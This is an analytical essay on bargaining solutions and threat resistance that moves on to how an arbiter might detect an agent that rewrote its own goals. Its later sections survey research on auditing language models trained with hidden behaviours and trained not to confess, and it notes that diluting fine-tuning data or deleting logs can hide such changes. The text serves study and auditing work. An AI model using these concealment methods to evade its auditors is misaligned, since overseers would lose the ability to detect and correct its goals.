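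The general formula follows from this equal split. Let T be the largest total the parties can achieve, and let t₁ and t₂ be their payoffs at the disagreement point. The first party gets t₁ plus half of the gain, T − t₁ − t₂, which comes to half of T plus half of t₁ − t₂. The threats therefore matter only through the difference between t₁ and t₂. One party wants this difference to be as large as possible and the other wants it to be as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The value of such a game is the result when both sides play as well as they can. If U₁ and U₂ are the two parties' utilities, measured in money, then:

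First party's award = ½ × max(U₁ + U₂) + ½ × value of the zero-sum game over U₁ − U₂

The second party gets the rest of T. Kalai and Kalai call this the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Their *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) shows that several older solutions with variable threats, including Nash's, reduce to it when two parties can pay each other and value money linearly. The solution in *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), which works for any number of players, also gives the CoCo value when there are only two.

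The result seems reasonable for hot-dog vendors, but less so when one party can shoot the other. Suppose Bob can rest, help Alice or shoot her. Alice can do nothing except pay Bob. Helping her costs him $2 and is worth $10 to her. Shooting her costs him $1 and is as bad for her as losing $100.

| Bob's action | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total | Alice's minus Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
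| Help | 10 | −2 | 8 | 12 |
| Shoot | −100 | −1 | −101 | −99 |

The largest total is 8, and Bob makes the difference as small as possible by threatening to shoot. Alice's award is therefore $4 − $49.50 = −$45.50, and Bob's is $4 + $49.50 = $53.50. Bob helps Alice, and she pays him $55.50. Without the gun, each would have got $4, so Bob gains $49.50 from being able to shoot, even though he would rather not do it. This example and its variations below are calculated from the published formulas, not taken from the literature.

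Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, made the same complaint in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. If everyone used the CoCo value, they would all have a reason to invent worse ways of hurting others, if only to influence negotiations. In a two-player game, if one player is indifferent to an option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, having that option is worth $500 to the first player.

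To avoid this, a rule has to give up at least one of the CoCo value's attractive properties. Kalai and Kalai report that it is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- The parties achieve the largest possible total.
- If one party's payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome, its award is higher too.
- Adding a fixed amount to all of a party's payoffs adds that amount to its award.
- A new action that is equivalent to a random mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
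- A party never gets less because it has gained an action.

They defend the last condition by arguing that an arbiter should reward parties for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because this helps everyone find the largest total. Diffractor thinks this condition should be dropped. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, its driver can't swerve, so a sensible opponent will. Adding a steering wheel makes that driver worse off, because the opponent can now insist that the driver sometimes swerve. Similarly, if nature forced Bob to fire a gun, Alice might pay a lot to stop it, but she might not be willing to pay if Bob could simply put the gun down.

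### Fallbacks that leave out coercion

One way to keep Bob from gaining by threats is to compute the award from a disagreement point at which nobody coerces anybody. Gauthier used such a baseline in his theory that morality consists of terms rational agents would agree to. Before they bargain, his agents must satisfy what he called the Lockean proviso. Roughly, nobody may make other people worse off than they would have been without any interaction, except to avoid becoming worse off by the same measure.

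The proviso rules out shooting Alice, so Bob rests at the disagreement point. If the two split the $8 gain from his help equally, each gets $4 and Bob gains nothing from having the gun. This remains true if Bob rewrites himself to enjoy shooting people. Leaving Alice alone makes him no worse off than if she didn't exist, so the proviso still rules out shooting her, however much he would enjoy it.

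However, Gauthier's baseline permits the $80 demand, as does the harm test that compares B's position with what it would have been if B had never met A. It is also hard to see why Bob should accept the baseline. Gauthier, whose agents may be indifferent to one another, answers that people won't cooperate with anyone who preys on them. But Bob can shoot Alice without her cooperation, so if he values shooting her at $30, this answer gives him little reason to settle for $4. The arbiter would have to enforce the baseline or defend it on moral grounds.

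Diffractor first tried a less moral approach, in which the fallback is whatever the parties would do if the talks failed. Each party's strategy must be its best response to the other's, so neither can choose a strategy merely because the other fears it. The parties then maximize their total payoff and split the gain equally. In the shooting game, Bob's best choice without an agreement is to rest, so he and Alice get $4 each.

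In a Nash equilibrium, each party's strategy is a best response to the other's. Diffractor preferred correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, assigns each party an action and neither gains by deviating. These equilibria are easier to compute, and choosing randomly between two of them produces another. But a game can have many of them, favouring different parties, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose among them. It was also unclear how to extend the approach to more than two parties, because what a group can achieve depends on whether everyone else is cooperating or fighting.

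A reader of the post argued that requiring the fallback to be an equilibrium gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain, so that the equilibrium moves closer to the fallback they would have chosen under the CoCo value. The reader didn't consider this a very strong objection, because as far as they knew, the scheme didn't reward honesty about preferences anyway.

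The shooting game makes the objection look stronger. Suppose Bob rewrites himself so that shooting Alice is worth one cent to him instead of costing him $1. Without an agreement he would now shoot her, so the fallback gives Alice −$100 and Bob one cent. They gain $107.99 by agreeing, and half of this goes to Bob, who ends up with about $54 while Alice loses about $46. He has raised his award by $50 by giving himself a slight desire to shoot her. The requirement that threats be sincere protected Alice from a Bob who was reluctant to shoot, but he could also see from it exactly which preference to change.

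The CoCo value is also open to manipulation. Kalai and Kalai describe a procedure that gets parties to share private information, but it covers only facts the parties can establish together after the game, such as the weather or market conditions. Kalai and Kalai exclude private states of mind, such as a person's satisfaction from owning a work of art. So the arbiter can't use this procedure to check what Bob says about his feelings towards shooting, or to stop him from changing them.

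### Threat resistance and the ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal starts from the condition that a bargaining rule be threat-resistant, meaning that its awards never change when every player is given buttons that destroy other players' utility. Pressing a button doesn't reduce the player's own utility or prevent any other action, and some players' buttons may be much more powerful than others'. Under such a rule, nobody gains by building a button.

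For games like the one between Alice and Bob, in which only one party can act and the other can only pay, Diffractor found a simple rule that meets this condition. It is a special case of what Diffractor calls the ROSE value:

Bob's award = max U₂

Alice's award = max(U₁ + U₂) − max U₂

Here U₁ is Alice's utility and U₂ is Bob's. Bob gets as much as he could have got by doing what he likes best, and Alice gets the rest. In the shooting game, Bob likes resting best, which is worth 0 to him, so the award is 8 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Alice pays him $2 to cover his cost of helping, perhaps with an extra cent to persuade him. The gun has no effect on the award, because shooting is neither Bob's favourite action nor the one with the largest total utility.

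Diffractor proved that this is the only rule for such games that meets five conditions:

1. Each party gets at least as much as it could secure without an agreement.
2. Adding or removing a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing.
3. The parties don't settle for an outcome if another would be better for both.
4. Bob never gets less because he has gained an action, or more because he has lost one.
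5. The award doesn't change if Bob brings a gun that he has no wish to fire for its own sake.

The proof starts with a smaller game and builds up to the real one. In the smaller game, Bob has only two actions: pressing a button, which gives Alice 8 and Bob 0, and helping, which is the only one of his original actions that gives Alice at least 8. Bob can secure 0 by pressing the button, Alice gets at least 8 whatever he does, and no outcome has a total above 8. The award must therefore be 8 for Alice and 0 for Bob.

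Next, Bob gains the power to destroy any amount of either party's payoff. By the fifth condition, this doesn't change the award. He then gains two more actions, resting and shooting. He could already match the payoffs from resting by pressing the button and destroying 8 of Alice's payoff, and those from shooting by pressing the button and destroying 108 of hers and 1 of his own. Both actions therefore duplicate options he already had, so by the second condition, adding them doesn't change the award either.

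The last step removes the button and the power to destroy, which leaves Bob with his three original actions. Under the fourth condition, losing options can't raise his award, and it can't fall either because he can still secure 0 by resting. The third condition then gives Alice the remaining 8.

When both parties can act, Diffractor imagines that one of them moves first. The first mover commits to an action and gives the other just enough to make it respond in whatever way produces the largest total. The second mover then proposes the best outcome overall, guarantees the first mover as much as it would have received under its own plan, and keeps the rest. Each party is awarded the average of what it would get under the two possible orders, which is why the rule is called random-order surplus extraction, or ROSE.

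A rule that resists threats doesn't necessarily favour the weaker party. If the first hot-dog vendor moves first, it commits to the beach. The second vendor could make $100 there, so the first pays it $20 to go to the airport instead. The first vendor makes $580 and the second makes $100. If the second vendor moves first, it also commits to the beach, where the first vendor could make $300. The second could pay the first $60 to go to the airport and keep $140. The first vendor therefore offers the second a deal that leaves it with a total of $140 if it goes to the airport, and keeps $540. On average, the first vendor gets $560 and the second gets $120, compared with $440 and $240 under the CoCo value.

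Like the CoCo value, the formula gives each party half of the largest total, plus or minus an adjustment for relative strength. But the adjustment compares how much each could extract as the first mover, rather than how far each could get ahead of the other. A weapon that harms the other party equally whatever that party does can't increase the amount extracted, because the harm reduces the total by as much as it reduces what the victim could get alone. Diffractor also showed that the parties get the same amounts if each uses Yudkowsky's method of randomly refusing greedy offers and they then share what the refusals would have wasted.

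ROSE can give people little reward for doing something useful. Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which one party can either do nothing or give up $1 so that the other gains $3. Under the CoCo value, the second party pays the first $2, so each gains $1. Under ROSE, the second party pays only $1, so the first gains nothing and the second gains $2. Similarly, a baker with a fresh loaf that he would otherwise throw away gets only about a cent for it under ROSE. He can recover the cost of his ingredients by agreeing on the sale before he bakes, but he still makes almost no profit.

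### Threats that depend on what the victim does

Diffractor called the condition threat resistance rather than threat immunity because it covers only unconditional harm. A threatener can still gain from harm that it withholds if the victim does what it wants.

Suppose Alice can work for herself, which earns her $10, or for Bob, which earns him $6 and her nothing. At first, Bob has no actions. ROSE gives Alice $10 and Bob nothing, and this doesn't change if Bob gets a weapon that costs her $100 whatever she does. Now suppose he can instead set a trap at no cost to himself. The trap leaves her with a loss of $100 if she works for herself, but has no effect if she works for him.

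If Bob moves first, he would set the trap, and Alice's best response would be to work for him. She can do better by offering him the same $6 to leave the trap unset while she works for herself, which leaves her with $4. If she moves first, she commits to working for herself and keeps all $10, because Bob gains nothing by setting the trap. ROSE averages the two cases and gives Alice $7 and Bob $3, so the trap is worth $3 to him.

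Under ROSE, the value of a conditional threat depends on what the threatener gets if the victim gives in, not on how much the victim would suffer. A trap that cost Alice $1,000 would therefore also be worth $3 to Bob. Diffractor considers this a large improvement on the CoCo value but not a full solution. If both parties became experts at conditional threats, ROSE would come close to tossing a coin to decide who gets their way.

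It isn't obvious that a bargaining rule should ignore all conditional threats. A homeowner who is ready to defend his gold makes burglary much worse for the burglar without changing the burglar's other options, as a trap does. Most people wouldn't want the rule to treat the gold as undefended. Offers of reward have much the same form, since they also make one response better than the others. Diffractor later reported finding another candidate rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but still had a lot to check.

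### When Bob comes to value the shooting itself

The fifth condition applies only if Bob doesn't want to fire the gun for its own sake. The original Bob doesn't, but he can rewrite his utility function so that shooting Alice is worth $30 to him. Shooting is then his favourite action, so under ROSE he gets $30 and Alice gets $8 − $30 = −$22. Bob helps her, and she pays him $32. By his original utility function, he has gained $30 without shooting anyone.

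The table shows how the awards change with the value that Bob gives to shooting:

| Value of shooting to Bob | ROSE: Alice, Bob | CoCo: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (original) | 8, 0 | −45.50, 53.50 |
| 30 | −22, 30 | −61, 69 |
| 108 | −100, 108 | −100, 108 |

At $108, ROSE protects Alice no better than the CoCo value does. Bob would stop just below $108, which still gets him almost $108 for helping her. At $108, shooting her produces as large a total as helping her. Above $108, under the rule he would shoot her and get no payment, which his original utility function values at −1.

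Bob therefore has more to gain from rewriting himself under ROSE than under the CoCo value. The CoCo value already counts his threat in full, even though he doesn't want to carry it out, and each extra dollar he values shooting at raises his award by only 50 cents. Under ROSE, the gun is worth nothing to him until he wants to use it, and each further dollar then raises his award by a dollar. If he rewrites his original utility function to value shooting at just below $108, he gains about $54 under the CoCo value and about $108 under ROSE.

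He also risks very little. If Alice refuses to pay, the rewritten Bob shoots her, which costs him only $1 by his original function. Rewriting himself to value shooting at $30 is therefore worthwhile for the original Bob if he thinks she is more than about 3 per cent likely to pay. By contrast, an agent that rewrites itself to refuse any share of the $100 below $80 risks the $50 it would otherwise have received.

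The proof fails at the step that adds shooting back to Bob's available actions. Under his original utility function, shooting gives Alice −100 and Bob −1, and he could produce the same payoffs by destroying utility from the button's payoffs of 8 for Alice and 0 for him. Under the rewritten function, shooting gives him 30. He can't raise his payoff from 0 to 30 by destroying utility, so shooting is no longer a duplicate and the second condition doesn't apply.

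No rule can treat Alice better than ROSE does if it uses Bob's present utility function and gives each party at least what it can secure alone. The rewritten Bob can secure $30 by shooting Alice, whatever she does. The largest total is $8, so any rule that gives him at least $30 must leave Alice with a loss of at least $22, which is exactly her loss under ROSE.

A bargaining rule is continuous if tiny changes in what the parties want cause only tiny changes in the award. When a reader asked why a rule should be continuous, Diffractor answered in part that if your counterpart's preferences shift slightly, you should be able to recreate its original incentives with small conditional payments and bargain from there. If Bob comes to value shooting at one cent, Alice can pay him a cent not to shoot and then bargain as before. This avoids the $50 jump that the best-response fallback produced. But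 the same method has Alice pay $30 when Bob values shooting at $30, and that payment is his whole reward for rewriting himself, so a continuous rule can still make large rewrites profitable.

Another of Diffractor's examples shows why it is hard to stop paying. Several housemates live with a bomb that will destroy the house unless somebody puts a dollar into it. Diffractor treats the bomb as a player whose utility is 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. An early version of ROSE for more than two players gave the bomb too little, so the bomb would have exploded. Diffractor changed the rule so that every player gets at least what it could secure alone, and the bomb gets its dollar. Paying is sensible if nobody chose the bomb's utility function. But if a housemate built the bomb and collects the money, paying gives him a reason to build one that requires more money.

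The $80 demand also works against ROSE, but in a different way. When parties have to agree on an outcome and can't pay each other separately, ROSE uses the disagreement point only to limit how much each can ask for. In the $100 game, each can ask for at most $100, and ROSE awards them $50 each. A's power to do $40 of damage after a breakdown was worth $20 to A under the Nash solution, but it is worth nothing under ROSE because it changes neither limit.

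A's refusal changes one of the limits. If accepting a share below $80 carries a disutility of 10,000 for A, B can ask for an outcome worth only slightly more than $20 to it, while A can still ask for the full $100. ROSE can permit more than one award in problems like this, and here it permits three. One gives A about $90, halfway between $100 and about $80. The other two give A about $80 on average. All three are much better for A than the $50 it would have received with its original function.

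### Computing ROSE from the original utility functions

An arbiter can close this gap by applying ROSE to the utility functions that the parties had before any strategic rewriting. If Bob has rewritten himself to value shooting at $30, his award depends on both the bargaining rule and the utility function that the arbiter uses:

| | Present utility function: Alice, Bob | Original utility function: Alice, Bob |
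|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | −61, 69 | −45.50, 53.50 |
| ROSE value | −22, 30 | 8, 0 |

Discounting the rewrite removes only what Bob gained by changing his utility function. Removing what he gained by having the gun takes a threat-resistant rule such as ROSE. An arbiter that discounts the rewrite but uses the CoCo value still makes Alice pay Bob $55.50, and one that uses ROSE but accepts Bob's present utility function makes her pay $32. If the arbiter uses both remedies, she pays only the $2 that his help costs him.

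Discounting rewritten utility functions can even hurt the victim of a threat if the bargaining rule doesn't resist threats. Alice could defend herself against the CoCo value by rewriting her utility function so that she no longer minded if Bob shot her. Threatening her would then achieve nothing, and each of them would get $4. An arbiter that discounted this strategic rewriting would go back to charging her $45.50. The combined rule from the previous section wouldn't protect her if the arbiter used the CoCo value to decide what Bob was entitled to, because her change leaves him with less than $53.50.

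Under ROSE, Alice has no reason to rewrite her utility function. Bob's award in this game doesn't depend on her function, and she gets everything else. Rewriting it could only change which action the arbiter chooses, and she does best by her original function when the arbiter chooses the action with the largest total under that function. Only Bob can gain by rewriting his function in this game, so discounting takes nothing from Alice.

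ROSE still has some other faults when it uses the agents' original utility functions. Discounting doesn't affect Bob's trap, because the trap gives him a new option without changing what he wants. It also doesn't help Alice if Bob always valued shooting people at $30, because his original function then entitles him to $30. An arbiter would need a content filter like Harsanyi's or a baseline like Gauthier's to deny him that.

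Discounting can also leave an agent like Dworkin's Jude with less than an equal share. Under ROSE, the party that gives up $1 so that another can gain $3 gets nothing. If it rewrote itself to value doing nothing at $1, ROSE would give each party $1, the same as the CoCo value. An arbiter that discounted the change would again give that party nothing.

The arbiter also has to give up the first of Diffractor's five conditions, if it is measured by Bob's rewritten utility function. The award that gives Alice 8 is now worth 0 to Bob, and he could get 30 by shooting her, so he will accept the award only if the arbiter can stop him.

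## When the rewritten agent refuses or hides the change

An advisory arbiter can discount a rewrite, but it can't make the rewritten agent accept the award. If A has rewritten its utility function so that accepting any share below $80 carries a disutility of 240, A will refuse a recommended $50, and both agents will get nothing.

B may then be tempted to settle privately. A is still willing to give B $20, which is better than nothing, and an advisory arbiter can't stop B from accepting. If B accepts, A gets its $80 and the ruling has made no difference. So an advisory ruling deters rewriting only if counterparts like B are prepared to lose money by following the ruling.

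A binding arbiter avoids this problem if it already holds what the parties are dividing. But if the $100 were expected profit from work A still had to do, A could respond to a $50 award by not doing the work.

### Three requirements that conflict

A cleverer rule might seem able to discount the rewrite and still offer A something it would accept. No rule can do this in every case. The proof below is original and doesn't come from the literature. It uses three requirements:

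- Acceptance: by its current utility function, each agent likes the award at least as much as no deal.
- Agreement: if some deal would make both agents better off than no deal, by their current utility functions, they reach one.
- Discounting: the award depends only on the agents' original utility functions, so rewriting never changes it.

Suppose a rule meets all three, and both agents originally value money linearly. If only A rewrites itself to refuse less than $80, an 80/20 split would still benefit both agents, so they must reach a deal, and that deal must give A at least $80. If only B does this, B must get at least $80 for the same reason. But the original utility functions are the same in both cases, so the award must be too. It would have to give each agent at least $80 out of $100, which is impossible.

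A lottery doesn't help if the disutility M is more than 100. Under any split, at least one agent gets less than $80. If we value each agent's share using the function that agent would have after rewriting, the two values add up to at most 100 − M, which is negative. No deal is worth zero to each agent, so any lottery with some chance of a deal has a negative total value. But A must value the award at zero or more when A has rewritten itself, and B must do so when B has, so the total can't be negative. The only remaining lottery never produces a deal, which breaks the agreement requirement.

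If only A can rewrite itself, a rule can meet all three requirements, but it must give A the whole $100 from the start, leaving nothing for a person who bargains with A. A could choose any threshold below $100 and any disutility, so a smaller award that didn't respond to A's rewriting would not always be acceptable to A.

In practice, an arbiter has to choose which requirement to give up. The table shows what happens when A alone demands $80:

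| Requirement given up | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Nash solution, using current functions | A $80, B $20 |
| Acceptance | Binding award, using original functions | $50 each, against A's wishes |
| Agreement | Advisory award, using original functions | Nothing for either |

Shlomi's procedure for answering greedy offers often ends without a deal, and it does not discount A's position, because B's odds of accepting depend on what A demands. Its advantage is that B can take away A's profit without needing anyone to enforce an award.

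Judging acceptance by A's original utility function would remove the contradiction only in theory. The original A would have taken $50, but the rewritten A decides whether to sign.

A similar conflict arises when the parties have private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that bargaining can't always be efficient when neither side knows the other's valuation. The conflict over discounting is harder to remove because it remains even if everyone knows both agents' past and present utility functions.

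### How often the arbiter must find the change

Suppose the arbiter finds and discounts A's rewrite with probability p, and otherwise gives A $80. A decides whether to rewrite itself while it still has its original utility function, so it bases the decision on how many dollars it expects to get.

If the arbiter is advisory and B doesn't give in, A gets nothing when the arbiter finds the change. Its average is

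80 × (1 − p)

If p is greater than 3/8 (37.5 per cent), this is less than the $50 A could have had by not rewriting its utility function. An advisory arbiter can therefore miss most rewrites and still deter them.

That result is fragile because it assumes that B never gives in after A refuses the award. If B gives in with probability q, p × (1 − q) must be greater than 3/8 to make rewriting unprofitable for A. When B gives in half the time, the arbiter has to find more than 75 per cent of rewrites. When B gives in more than 62.5 per cent of the time, A profits from rewriting even if the arbiter always finds out.

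With a binding arbiter, A gets $50 when the arbiter finds the change. Its average is

80 × (1 − p) + 50 × p = 80 − 30p

This is never below $50. Even if the arbiter finds 99 per cent of rewrites, A gains 30 cents on average by trying. The gain is small enough that other costs might outweigh it, such as the cost of later turning down $70 from someone else. But an arbiter that can't rely on such costs needs a penalty. If A also pays F dollars whenever the arbiter finds the change, its average is 80 − 30p − Fp, which is below $50 when

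F > 30 × (1 − p) / p

| Chance of finding the change | A's average, advisory | A's average, binding | Penalty a binding arbiter must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $72 | $77 | $270 |
| 25% | $60 | $72.50 | $90 |
| 37.5% | $50 | $68.75 | $50 |
| 50% | $40 | $65 | $30 |
| 90% | $8 | $53 | $3.33 |

A $50 penalty takes A's whole award, so it deters A as much as a breakdown does. If the arbiter detects fewer than 37.5 per cent of rewrites, taking the award isn't enough to deter A, so the arbiter needs access to A's other assets.

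A penalty is harder to defend than discounting alone, because the rewritten A would have to pay for a decision its earlier self made. If the money went to B, B would also have a reason to accuse A of rewriting itself.

### Discounting an agent that always had the demand

Suppose A has refused shares below $80 for as long as it has existed, and the arbiter wrongly concludes that it rewrote itself. Under the Nash solution, A should get $80. If the arbiter is advisory, A refuses the $50, so A loses $80 and B loses $20. If the arbiter is binding, the mistake moves $30 from A to B. A's loss may be much greater when measured by its own utility function, which values an imposed $50 at −190 and an $80 share at 80.

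Penalties increase the harm to an innocent agent that is wrongly flagged. With the smallest penalty that deters rewriting, the agent loses the $30 that the arbiter discounts plus a fine of 30 × (1 − p) / p dollars, for a total of 30/p dollars. If the arbiter wrongly flags innocent agents with probability e, an innocent agent loses an average of 30 × e/p dollars. So a good test wrongly flags a small share of innocent agents relative to the share of rewrites it catches.

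Suppose a lenient test catches half of all rewrites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent agents. Each flagged innocent agent loses $60, so the average innocent agent loses $3. A stricter test might catch only a quarter of rewrites but wrongly flag only 1 per cent of innocent agents. The average loss falls to $1.20, but each innocent agent the arbiter flags loses $120, which is more than the whole sum the agents were bargaining over.

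When deterrence works, a larger share of the agents that the arbiter flags are innocent. Suppose 100 agents arrive with the $80 demand, 40 of which rewrote themselves to make it. The lenient test catches 20 of these and wrongly flags three of the other 60. If agents learn about the rule and stop rewriting themselves, the arbiter still flags three of the 60, all of them innocent. It can't stop flagging agents, because rewriting would then become profitable again.

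Whether this is worthwhile depends on what would happen without the rule. If only A can rewrite itself, discounting protects B's $30 but doesn't increase the total, while each wrongful breakdown under an advisory arbiter destroys $100. If both agents can rewrite themselves, the game of chicken described earlier leaves them an average total of $64 instead of $100. Preventing one of these contests therefore saves $36 on average, so an advisory arbiter must prevent nearly three to make up for one wrongful breakdown.

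### Visible code and hidden history

A has to let B see its rewritten utility function, but it can hide the change by publishing its current code and deleting the logs that show its earlier one.

The agent's own testimony may be worthless even if it is sincere. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about an AI that can't rule out that an earlier version of itself planted false memories. An agent in that position could honestly tell the arbiter that it had always hated small shares, even if it had rewritten itself to hate them.

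Past behaviour is better evidence. If A accepted $60 from someone last year, it didn't refuse everything below $80 at the time. Miller and colleagues note that an agent can mislead observers through its behaviour only by acting against its own interests. If A planned to rewrite itself, it might first turn down low offers so that its record would match its new utility function. Refusing a $50 share would cost it more than the extra $30 it hoped to gain in one later negotiation, but less than the $60 it hoped to gain in two.

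Miller and colleagues also point out that others can partly predict the changes an agent makes to influence them. If A's demand is exactly what a hard bargainer would choose for the coming negotiation, the arbiter has some reason to suspect it. This evidence is weak, though, because an agent can have a profitable preference by luck.

A record outside A's control would be more reliable. A developer could deposit every version of the agent with a third party, or only a fingerprint of each one, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint proves that a version existed by a certain date, but not that it was the first. If A rewrote itself before the first deposit, the oldest version on record already has the $80 demand. An arbiter that relied on the record would treat that version as the original and award A $80. The arbiter would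 see the same record if a developer had built the agent with the demand from the start.

The arbiter could instead ask A for its history and draw conclusions if A refuses. Economists call the expected result unravelling. Suppose four equally common types of agent all demand $80 now, but their original utility functions would entitle them to $50, $60, $70 and $80. A binding arbiter awards each agent that proves its history its original entitlement, and awards each silent agent the average original entitlement of all silent agents. If everyone stayed silent, that average would be $65, so the agents entitled to $70 and $80 show their records. The average then falls to $55, so those entitled to $60 show theirs too. Only the agents entitled to $50 stay silent, so the arbiter can infer what a silent agent was entitled to.

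Di Giovanni and Clifton describe several conditions under which unravelling can fail, such as when disclosure is costly or nobody knows who is able to disclose. Suppose half the agents of each type have lost their records. Agents entitled to $50 or $60 can then withhold their records and claim to have lost them. Every agent that shows no records gets the average entitlement of that group, about $61.67, so an agent entitled to $50 gains $11.67 by hiding its history. An agent that always had the $80 demand but lost its records gets $18.33 too little.

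An honest agent may refuse inspection to protect other secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which one country offers to divide some territory with another but doesn't know how strong the other's army is. The second country could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but it keeps them out because they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a poor offer, and the second country goes to war if its army is strong. An AI agent might similarly refuse to share logs that contain both its original utility function and its security flaws.

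Di Giovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Each player submits a program whose disclosures can depend on the other players' programs. The second country's program could let the inspectors in only if the first country's program rules out attacking the weak point. If one player submits a program that departs from the agreed plan, the others hide their information from that player and punish it. They prove that players with this ability can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, if each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it.

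This could help honest agents prove their histories, but it wouldn't make a rewritten A accept $50. A can always get zero by refusing, and it values the $50 at less than zero. The theorem also assumes that players can't disclose anything false, so it still requires trustworthy records. In 2023, Di Giovanni and Clifton considered these abilities beyond current systems. An arbiter with less technology could use a program that reads an agent's logs and reports only the original utility function, which would at least keep the agent's other information private.

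### What auditors can learn about trained models

A language model has no written utility function for an auditor to read. The nearest thing to rewriting one is fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. Usually a developer decides to do it. An arbiter might have only the finished model to study, or might also have an earlier version.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an automated auditor could identify hidden behaviours when given only the finished model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. The auditor, itself a language model, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

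When the auditor could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. The hardest models to audit were trained on example conversations to show their behaviour, then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

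One of the tools altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. An arbiter that relied on such confessions could easily discount an innocent agent's position.

An agent that rewrites its goals to gain a bargaining advantage wants others to notice its current demand, so an arbiter will seldom have to search for it. The arbiter is more likely to need these methods to find the goals of an earlier version when nobody wrote them down. If it has both versions, it can also compare them directly to find what changed.

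In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the same random web text and measured the difference in internal activity over the first few words. Although the text had nothing to do with the training, words associated with this difference often named the subject of the training. When the researchers amplified the difference, the fine-tuned model wrote text that resembled its training material.

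They gave this information to an automated auditor and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. Some had been trained on false facts or bad advice, one to express a love of cats, and others to hide a secret word. The auditor identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models. The best auditor that could only chat with the two versions of each model managed 39 per cent, despite asking ten times as many questions. On finer details, the better-informed auditor scored at least four out of five for only 30 per cent of the models.

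The comparison doesn't always require the version from just before the change. For five sets of false facts, the auditor did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with an earlier version that hadn't yet been trained to chat. This would help an arbiter whose records have gaps.

But a developer could make the change much harder to find by mixing unrelated text into the training material. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training material significantly weakened the traces, and adding twice as much unrelated text as training material nearly eliminated one of the main signals. In some cases the model also learned the intended facts less well, so hiding a change may make it less effective. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a basic model into a chatbot, left few or no traces.

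Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a more recent method that copes better with this kind of dilution. A language model scores every possible next word before choosing one. The method compares these scores before and after fine-tuning, then lists the words whose scores most often rose sharply. It beat the earlier method at every level of dilution they tested, up to twice as much unrelated text as training material, and doesn't need access to the models' internal activity.

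They also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems rate answers, and then to hide them. Without any targeted questions, the method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", which pointed to a belief that recipes get better ratings if they contain it. But the word alone doesn't show whether chocolate raises or lowers the rating. Similarly, an arbiter might learn from such a list that A's training had something to do with prices, but not that A now refuses any share below $80.

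Ideally, an arbiter could get a plain description of what changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own fine-tuning and got accurate descriptions in two small demonstrations. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, warn that earlier methods readily produce false descriptions of changes that contain no information. They trained a separate model to read changes to Qwen3-14B and to report nothing when the change was empty or random. When it made 100 attempts to describe each change it hadn't seen before, at least one attempt was right for 16 per cent of new behaviours and 2 per cent of new facts, and an arbiter would still have to work out which of the 100 descriptions to believe.

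An advisory arbiter needs to detect 37.5 per cent of strategic rewrites. It would fall just short if it found them as often as the *AuditBench* auditor found hidden behaviours by chatting, which was 35.5 per cent of the time. A binding arbiter would have to set a penalty of about $105 at the 22.2 per cent detection rate, $22 at 58 per cent, or $3 at the 91 per cent that Minder and colleagues achieved when they could compare the model with an earlier version. These detection rates overstate how well an arbiter would do, because the researchers knew that every model had something to find. Even an auditor that correctly describes a change can't tell from the model alone whether the developer made it for strategic reasons.

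### Preferences without a settled utility function

Discounting also assumes that there is an original utility function to return to. *Utility Engineering* (2025) provides part of the case that language models have something like one, concluding that their choices form coherent value systems and that larger models' values are more coherent.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found further support with a stricter method. They had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then begin the task they chose. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks and to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models also made fewer cyclical choices, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which no utility function can represent. But the order of the options strongly influenced several models' choices, which the researchers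 corrected for statistically. An arbiter that didn't could mistake the effect of reordering its questions for a change in the model's preferences.

Consistent choices don't guarantee that a model acts on its preferences elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility function to the choices. The fitted functions predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. But when the researchers simply urged the models to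 do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time.

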